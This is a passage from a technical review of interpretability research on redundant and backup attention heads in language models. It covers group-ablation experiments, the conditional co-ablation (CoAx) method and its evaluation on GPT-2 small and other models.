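- Removing all 25 destroyed 72.9%, compared with a sum of 15.4%.

Removing L4H11 alone has almost no effect, but removing it after the 24 other heads has a large effect. Some of those heads can probably give the induction heads similar information, though the experiment doesn't show which ones.

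The five induction heads and the other 25 interact in the opposite direction. Removing the five destroyed 60.8%, so the damage from removing each group separately adds up to 133.7%, well above the 94.7% from removing both together. This makes sense if the 25 include heads that supply the induction heads' input, since copying needs both. The sign of the interaction therefore depends on how one divides the community, and Wang's general description of non-additivity as evidence of redundancy is too broad.

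He repeated the experiment in five other models. Of each model's five main induction heads, the table counts only those in the community, so that the two parts add up to the whole. The number of heads is a count, the difference is in percentage points, and every other figure is the percentage of the copying measure destroyed.

| Model | Heads in community | Main induction heads | Rest of community | Whole community | Whole minus sum | Random heads, same number |
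|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 | 60.8 | 72.9 | 94.7 | −39.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 | 4.7 | 75.4 | 93.4 | +13.3 | 2.0 |
| GPT-2 large | 184 | 1.0 | 102.0 | 108.5 | +5.5 | 23.9 |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 32 | 63.7 | 100.5 | 101.3 | −62.9 | 63.5 |
| Pythia 160M | 25 | 18.5 | 92.1 | 86.2 | −24.4 | 6.9 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 443 | 35.7 | 96.9 | 97.1 | −35.5 | 2.9 |

GPT-2 medium gives the best evidence that the rest of the community can replace the main induction heads. Removing those five heads alone does little damage, but removing them together with the rest of the community does more damage than the two separate removals combined. In the other five models, the damage from the two separate removals adds up to more than 100%, while the joint damage can hardly exceed 100% because almost no copying is left to destroy. This ceiling pushes the interaction towards negative values, so it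 could hide redundancy between the two parts.

### Controls for removing groups

Removing any large group can damage a model, so researchers need to compare the effect with that of removing random groups of the same size. It also helps to match the layers, because removing early heads may do a different amount of damage than removing late ones. In GPT-Neo, removing 32 random heads from outside the community reduced the copying measure by 63.5%, and Wang doesn't count this model as evidence. Matching layers can be impossible when the group is very large. In Pythia 2.8B, half of the heads in the layer-matched random groups came from the community, and removing these groups reduced the measure by 90.5%.

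Removing the 24 remaining heads in GPT-2 small destroyed 13.5% of copying, but removing one of the five random control groups destroyed 36.1%, so the 13.5% alone is weak evidence that the 24 heads matter for copying. Removing L4H11 as well destroyed 72.9%, which is much stronger evidence because none of the control groups for that test exceeded 3.5%.

Ideally, random groups should go through the whole factorial design, since some interaction is normal even without redundancy. Khemais shows one reason. Removing an attention head changes the input to the next MLP layer, which changes that layer's output. Two components that write independent terms in a simplified model can therefore interact in a real one. An interaction is more convincing evidence of redundancy if it is much larger than those between random groups.

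Repeating an experiment with a second kind of ablation can show whether the result depends on the replacement value. Wang uses averages, so one could test whether the interaction remains with values from another prompt. Its size may change, but a change of sign would suggest that the replacement causes part of the effect. With any replacement, removing many components at once can also push later activations outside their normal range.

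Finally, researchers should measure the damage on unrelated text. Removing the 30-head community in GPT-2 small raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.51 nats (natural-log units), compared with 0.09 for the five induction heads alone. The loss barely changed on the first random block but rose from 0.21 to 11.76 on the repeated block. The model had mostly stopped copying, but it had also suffered some wider damage. In GPT-2 large, removing the community raised the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats, so its 108.5% score is much weaker evidence about copying in particular.

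## Removing the known circuit and scanning again

A researcher who already knows some of the components behind a behaviour may be able to find their backups by removing the known components together, ablating each remaining component again, and seeing which ones now matter, without testing every combination. Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers in GPT-2 small in roughly this way. Gong and colleagues generalised the method as conditional co-ablation (CoAx), which also subtracts the effect each component had before the removal.

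### How conditional co-ablation works

The researcher supplies some prompts and a primary set, such as the three name movers. Every other component of the same kind is a candidate. The method then has five steps:

1. Run the intact model and save its logits.
2. Ablate each candidate alone and measure how much the logits change.
3. Ablate the whole primary set and save the resulting logits as a new reference.
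4. Keep the primary set ablated, ablate each candidate again, and measure the change from the new reference.
5. Subtract each candidate's effect in step 2 from its effect in step 4, and rank the candidates by this growth.

Consider a toy model whose output is a single number. The primary component adds 1. The backup adds 0.1 while the primary is working and 0.8 once it is gone. A third component is irrelevant and adds nothing, and a fourth always adds 0.9. The output is 2.0 in the intact model and 1.7 without the primary. CoAx squares each effect before subtracting, which gives:

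| Candidate | Effect in the intact model | Effect without the primary | Growth of the squared effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.63 |
| Irrelevant component | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Steady contributor | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

In the intact model, ablating the backup has almost as little effect as ablating the irrelevant component. Removing the known circuit makes the backup's effect clearly larger than the irrelevant component's, but still smaller than the steady contributor's. The backup ranks first only if we sort components by how much their effects grew after the removal.

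A real model has thousands of logits, so CoAx needs one number for the size of a change. It weights each token by its probability in the normal run and takes the variance of the logit changes. If an ablation lowers the logit of token $t$ by $v_t$, the token's normal probability is $p_t$, and $\bar v$ is the weighted average of the changes, the size is

$$\mathcal{E} = \sum_t p_t\,(v_t - \bar v)^2.$$

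Subtracting the average removes any change that is the same for every token, since such a change doesn't affect the probabilities. The weights reduce the influence of unlikely tokens. Lowering the logit of one token by 1 gives a size of 0.25 if the token's probability is 0.5, but only about 0.001 if its probability is 0.001. For small changes, this measure is about twice the KL divergence. The measure doesn't use the right answer, so CoAx works without labelled prompts.

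### Why two scans capture every interaction

Growth includes interactions of every size between a candidate and the primary set. Take a primary set of two components, P and Q, and a candidate U. The formula for splitting joint damage gives seven contributions when all three are gone: one for each component, one for each pair and one for the triple. Removing only P and Q gives the three contributions that don't involve U. The extra damage from U is therefore

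$$\delta_{PQU} - \delta_{PQ} = I_U + I_{PU} + I_{QU} + I_{PQU}.$$

The first term, $I_U$, is the damage from ablating U in the intact model. Subtracting it leaves the three interactions between U and the primary set. If the primary set is the three name movers, seven interactions remain: three pairs, three triples and one among all four heads.

If P, Q and U can each turn on an OR gate alone, only their three-way interaction is non-zero, and removing U has its full effect of 1 once P and Q are both gone.

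The two scans give only the sum of these interactions. Positive and negative interactions can cancel, and the sum doesn't show which members of the primary set the candidate replaces. The equation also applies to the logit changes before CoAx squares them. If a candidate has no effect in the intact model, its score is the squared size of this sum. Otherwise, the score also depends on whether the new effect points in the same direction as the old one.

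The number of runs grows in proportion to the number of candidates. GPT-2 small has 141 heads besides the name movers, so CoAx takes 283 runs per prompt after the intact run. Scoring the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B with 48 prompts took six minutes on one GPU.

### Finding the backups in GPT-2 small

Gong and colleagues tested how well CoAx and two gradient-based scores, attribution patching and the GradDrop version of AtP\*, ranked the eight documented backups above the other 133 heads. They measured this with ROC-AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen head from the other 133. A random ranking would score about 0.5 and a perfect one 1. The results are averages over four sets of 96 prompts.

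| Score | Intact model | Name movers removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual ablation | 0.603 | 0.758 | 0.941 (CoAx) |
| Attribution patching | 0.650 | 0.767 | 0.911 |
| AtP\* with GradDrop | 0.665 | 0.779 | 0.938 |

All three rows show the same pattern, so most of the improvement comes from comparing the two states rather than from the method used to measure the effect in each. Attribution patching reaches 0.911 with only one forward and one backward pass per state, but it needs a chosen output, here the margin between the two names. In an artificial test, the gradient score in the removed state fell from 0.95 to 0.59 as the backups' effects pointed less towards the chosen output, while CoAx stayed at 0.90.

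The larger interactions seem to matter little on this task. A version of CoAx that adds up only the pair interactions scored 0.927, though it took 567 runs instead of 283.

An AUC of 0.941 can still leave many mistakes at the top of the list, because so few of the heads are backups. CoAx put four documented backups in its top eight, five in its top fifteen and six in its top twenty. Eight heads drawn at random would include about 0.5 backups on average, so four is a large improvement, but half of the top eight are still wrong by these labels.

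Subtracting squared effects may explain some of the misses. When an effect rises from 0.1 to 0.5, its square grows by 0.24, but when an effect rises from 1.0 to 1.2, its square grows by 0.44. Heads that already had large effects can therefore outrank backups that were nearly dormant. Gong and colleagues also tried dividing the later effect by the earlier one, which scored 0.984 and put all eight backups in the top twenty. The difference between the two versions was not statistically clear. They kept subtraction because it fits the equation above and avoids dividing by numbers close to zero.

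The labels are imperfect too. At least two of the listed heads can't respond to the name movers' removal, and at least two unlisted ones behave like backups, so some of the apparent errors may not be errors. The score is also uncertain because there are only eight backups. Its spread between prompt sets was 0.004, but a bootstrap, which resamples the data to estimate uncertainty, gave a much wider 95% interval of 0.885 to 0.986.

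A more basic worry is that Wang and colleagues made their list by removing the name movers and scanning again, which favours any method that does the same. Ranking heads by how much their direct contribution to the margin grew, the method closest to theirs, scored 0.971. Gong and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the five heads they had picked out without removing anything. CoAx scored 0.983 on these, compared with 0.444 for single ablation. This largely answers the worry about CoAx, but the low score for single ablation partly reflects how the five were chosen, since each had to contribute little in the intact model.

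### Whether the growth depends on the right primary set

Removing any three heads disturbs the model, and the backups might be sensitive to any disturbance. To test this, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the margin and overall change in the output. When these sets replaced the name movers as the primary set, the AUC averaged about 0.40, slightly worse than chance.

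Larger disturbances didn't help either. Removing the S-inhibition heads damaged the margin over four times as much as removing the name movers, but gave an AUC of only 0.688. Removing the induction heads gave 0.359. This is probably because these earlier heads help supply much of the same information to both the name movers and their backups. A primary set should therefore contain components that a backup could replace, but not those that the backup depends on. The same problem may limit Punzo and colleagues' searches for a second circuit, since the edges they deleted first may include some that a backup also needs.

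The method is affected less by missing heads in the primary set than by irrelevant ones. The AUC was 0.94 with a single name mover in the set and 0.97 with two. With all three name movers, the AUC fell to 0.92 after adding one irrelevant head, 0.84 after two, 0.81 after three and 0.74 after four. When it is unclear whether a head belongs in the primary set, leaving it out seems safer.

Rescaling by LayerNorm doesn't explain the results. Holding the scale at its normal values raised the AUC to 0.983, because it reduced the other heads' growth more than the backups' growth. The choice of replacement value made little difference to CoAx, which scored between 0.941 and 0.974 with zeros, averages, resampled values and random noise. It mattered more for single ablation, which rose from 0.603 with zeros to 0.753 with averages, so the main comparison uses the replacement least favourable to single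 ablation.

### Whether the top heads do the missing work

A good ranking doesn't prove that the highest-ranked heads compensate for the name movers, so Gong and colleagues tested the top eight heads from several methods in three ways.

- They removed the name movers and held the selected heads at their normal outputs, so that these heads couldn't respond. A larger drop in the margin means that the response mattered more.
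- They added the selected heads to a circuit without backups and measured its incompleteness, using the removal of the name movers as the only test. Lower is better.
- They removed the selected heads together with the name movers and compared each prompt's margin with its margin after the documented backups' removal. A smaller difference means a closer match.

| Heads selected by | Drop when held at normal outputs | Incompleteness after adding them | Difference from removing the documented backups |
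|---|---|---|---|
| Published list of backups | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0 |
| CoAx | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Effect after removal only | 0.03 | 0.18 | 1.71 |
| Co-activation | 1.97 | 0.40 | 1.79 |
| AtP\* in the intact model | 1.36 | 0.31 | 2.70 |
| Random choice | 0.27 | 0.50 | 1.24 |

The circuit's incompleteness was 0.47 with no added heads. Adding the heads CoAx chose halved it, but adding those chosen without the subtraction reduced it further, to 0.18. Incompleteness here is the gap between two averages, so very different heads can reduce it. Gong and colleagues argue that the eight heads behind the 0.18 produce the right overall change without being the missing backups. The other two columns support this, since only one of the eight is on the published list and stopping them from responding barely affected the margin.

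Holding heads at their normal outputs does not identify backups any better. The eight heads that AtP\* selected include no documented backup, yet holding them fixed did more damage than holding the heads CoAx selected. Holding an eraser such as L10H7 fixed would also lower the margin, because it would keep suppressing the right name as strongly as before.

The last column shows CoAx's best result relative to the other methods, but the effect of removing its choices doesn't closely match that of the documented removal. Removing the name movers and the documented backups lowers the margin by 1.30. Removing CoAx's choices instead gives a margin that differs from the documented removal's by an average of 0.99 per prompt, compared with 1.24 for a random choice. CoAx matched the whole output distribution at the answer position much better than random heads did, with a KL divergence from the documented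 removal of 0.17, compared with 0.47. CoAx therefore seems to have found an important part of the backup mechanism without reproducing the published group.

### Other behaviours and other models

No other model has a comparable list of documented backups, so Gong and colleagues used indirect tests elsewhere. They also ran one indirect test on GPT-2 small, removing four primary sets in turn: the name movers, the S-inhibition heads, the induction heads and the duplicate-token heads. After each removal, they held one remaining head at a time at its normal output and counted the further loss as the repair that head had provided. They compared these losses with the CoAx scores, using separate prompts for the two measurements.

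The agreement was weak, with an average rank correlation of 0.12 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.20). The correlation was about 0.20 for the name movers and the induction heads, 0.07 for the S-inhibition heads and 0.03 for the duplicate-token heads. It was positive in 11 of 12 combinations of primary set and prompt format, so there is some relationship, but CoAx scores would poorly predict how much repair an individual head provides. Erasers may explain part of the mismatch, because they count as repair in this measurement and can get low CoAx scores.

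The other test used eight models outside the GPT-2 family, with 160 million to 8 billion parameters. The task was to copy a repeated sequence of random tokens, and the primary set was each model's four strongest induction heads. Each method picked ten more heads, and Gong and colleagues removed these together with the primary set. The score was the resulting damage divided by the damage from removing the primary set and ten random heads, so a score above 1 means the chosen heads did more damage than random ones. CoAx scored above 1 in all eight models, from 1.88 in Pythia 160M to 22.46 in Qwen2.5 7B.

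The averages in the table give each of the six model families equal weight. The last column excludes Qwen because its scores are so large that they dominate the comparison.

| Heads selected by | Average | Average without Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| AtP\* | 6.86 | 3.76 |
| CoAx | 6.70 | 3.55 |
| Attribution patching | 6.59 | 3.43 |
| Single ablation | 4.20 | 4.41 |
| Next strongest induction heads | 3.75 | 3.77 |
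| Co-activation | 2.63 | 2.86 |

AtP\* narrowly beats CoAx on average even though it uses only the intact model, and with Qwen excluded, single ablation beats both. This isn't strong evidence against CoAx, because the test measures total damage, including what the ten heads contribute when the induction heads are intact. A head that always matters therefore scores well on the test, while CoAx subtracts that part of its effect. The results show that CoAx finds heads that matter for copying in a range of models. Showing that they are backups would require comparing the joint damage with the sum of the separate damages.

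### Co-activation as a way to propose groups

Gong and colleagues tested a method on GPT-2 small that doesn't remove any components. It ranks heads by co-activation, meaning how strongly the size of each head's output correlates with the sizes of the name movers' outputs across prompts. Its AUC was 0.93, just below CoAx's 0.941.

Some of that success comes from layer position. All eight documented backups are in the last three layers, and co-activation tends to rank late heads higher. When Gong and colleagues ranked only the heads in those layers, co-activation fell to 0.776, while CoAx scored 0.909. Co-activation still did better than chance, so it could provide a shortlist using very little compute. It should work best for parallel copies, which are active on the same prompts, and for backups that are only partly dormant. It can't detect a backup that is inactive in every normal run, because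 there is no activity to correlate.

Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, used co-activation to propose whole groups of heads without starting from a primary set. For each of 2,000 inputs, Xu recorded the largest attention weight that each head gave to any token, and marked the head as focused if that weight was above the head's median. A statistical model then estimated how well each head's state predicted every other head's, and a clustering algorithm grouped heads with strong links. Xu relied partly on labels from earlier work on what individual heads do to choose the number of clusters and the group to test.

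Xu then removed each proposed group and compared the damage with the damage from removing five random groups of the same size. Xu calls this check closure. Positive changes in loss mean worse predictions.

| Model and input | Heads removed | Change in loss | Average change for random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, artificial sequences | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 |
| Pythia 1B, artificial sequences | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 |
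| OLMo 1B, ordinary text | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 |
| Pythia 1B, ordinary text | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 |
| OLMoE, text where the group appeared | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 |
| OLMoE, other text | 22 | −1.25 | −0.20 |

Xu counts the first four results as passes, though he calls the 25-head group a weak one. OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only some of its MLP blocks, failed. Xu found its group of heads by clustering inputs that used similar blocks. The statistical pattern was stronger than in random divisions of the same inputs, but removing the heads improved the model's predictions. So heads can be active together without being jointly useful, at least by this measure.

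On ordinary text, removing the nine heads from Pythia lowered the right token's logit by 3.00 but raised the loss by only 0.05. This difference isn't good evidence of redundancy, though Xu takes it as a sign that later components partly rebuild what the heads had contributed. If every logit fell by 3, the probabilities and the loss would stay the same without any rebuilding. Accuracy did fall, from 27.9% to 21.1%, so the heads matter.

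The closure test shows whether a group matters, but not whether its members replace one another. Removing five additive heads together could do as much damage as removing five redundant ones. To distinguish these cases, one would also have to remove the members separately, or remove part of the group and scan the rest, as CoAx does. This also applies to the groups that Wang proposed from a model's weights.

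Xu's experiments on partly trained models give another reason not to rely on a structural clue alone. Early in Pythia's training, removing heads that already attended strongly to the previous token did not harm predictions. In OLMo, heads that would later attend to the first token were important before they developed that pattern. In GPT-2 small, attention to the right name identifies the documented backups well, with an AUC of 0.96, but using that clue requires knowing what a name mover looks like.

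### Backups that hide other backups

Removing the primary set doesn't reveal every backup if the backups can also replace each other. Suppose the primary component writes 1, backup B1 writes 0.7 when the primary is missing, and backup B2 writes 0.49 when both the primary and B1 are missing. With the primary removed, ablating B1 lowers the output from 0.7 to 0.49, so its effect is only 0.21. Ablating B2 has no effect, so CoAx detects B1 weakly and misses B2.

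The remedy is to add B1 to the primary set and scan again. Ablating B2 now lowers the output by 0.49. Gong and colleagues note that a repeated search can reuse the measurements from the intact model, so each round needs only about one run per candidate. But each round also risks adding a wrong head, and their contamination results suggest that such errors would build up.

Repeating the scan can't help if B1 and B2 can each restore the full output alone. Once the primary is removed, ablating either backup does no damage, so the first round finds nothing to add to the circuit. The researcher would then have to ablate candidates in pairs as well.

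Ahmad and colleagues found that one head, L10H7, partly hides the response of another, L11H10, though neither is a backup. L11H10, a negative name mover, responded irregularly when they varied the signal from two name movers. When they varied L10H7 as well, the response became nearly linear and its slope almost quadrupled. They conclude that L10H7 had been absorbing most of L11H10's response.

The need for a primary set is a greater obstacle. Gong and colleagues treat finding one as a separate problem. In GPT-2 small, the name movers stood out because they write directly to the output, but parallel copies that feed a saturated component further upstream might not stand out. One could try each head as a primary set of one, which amounts to testing all pairs. This might work in a small model, since a single name mover was enough to reveal most of the backups.

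### Repair that growth doesn't measure

CoAx looks for components that matter more after the removal, so it can leave out those that help by doing less. When McDougall and colleagues removed the name movers, the two negative name movers accounted for 39% of the self-repair. The negative name movers have less to oppose after the removal, so their growth is negative. Leaving them out is useful to someone looking only for backups. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) reports group ablations on the same task, using average activations, in which the name movers interacted most strongly with the negative name movers. Ranking by interaction size alone would therefore have put the negative name movers first.

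But a real backup can also have negative growth if its effect changes direction. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' tests, L11H2's effect on the margin went from harmful (0.36) to helpful (0.24), so its squared effect on the margin shrank from about 0.13 to 0.06. CoAx measures the whole output, so it may not find negative growth for L11H2, but also checking the signed change in the margin would catch such cases.

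Almost all of these tests also concern attention heads. Gong and colleagues applied CoAx to groups of MLP neurons only to check that the procedure runs, and Rushing and Nanda found that the neurons involved in repair change from prompt to prompt. CoAx averages over prompts before ranking, so a neuron that takes over on only a few of them could score close to zero.
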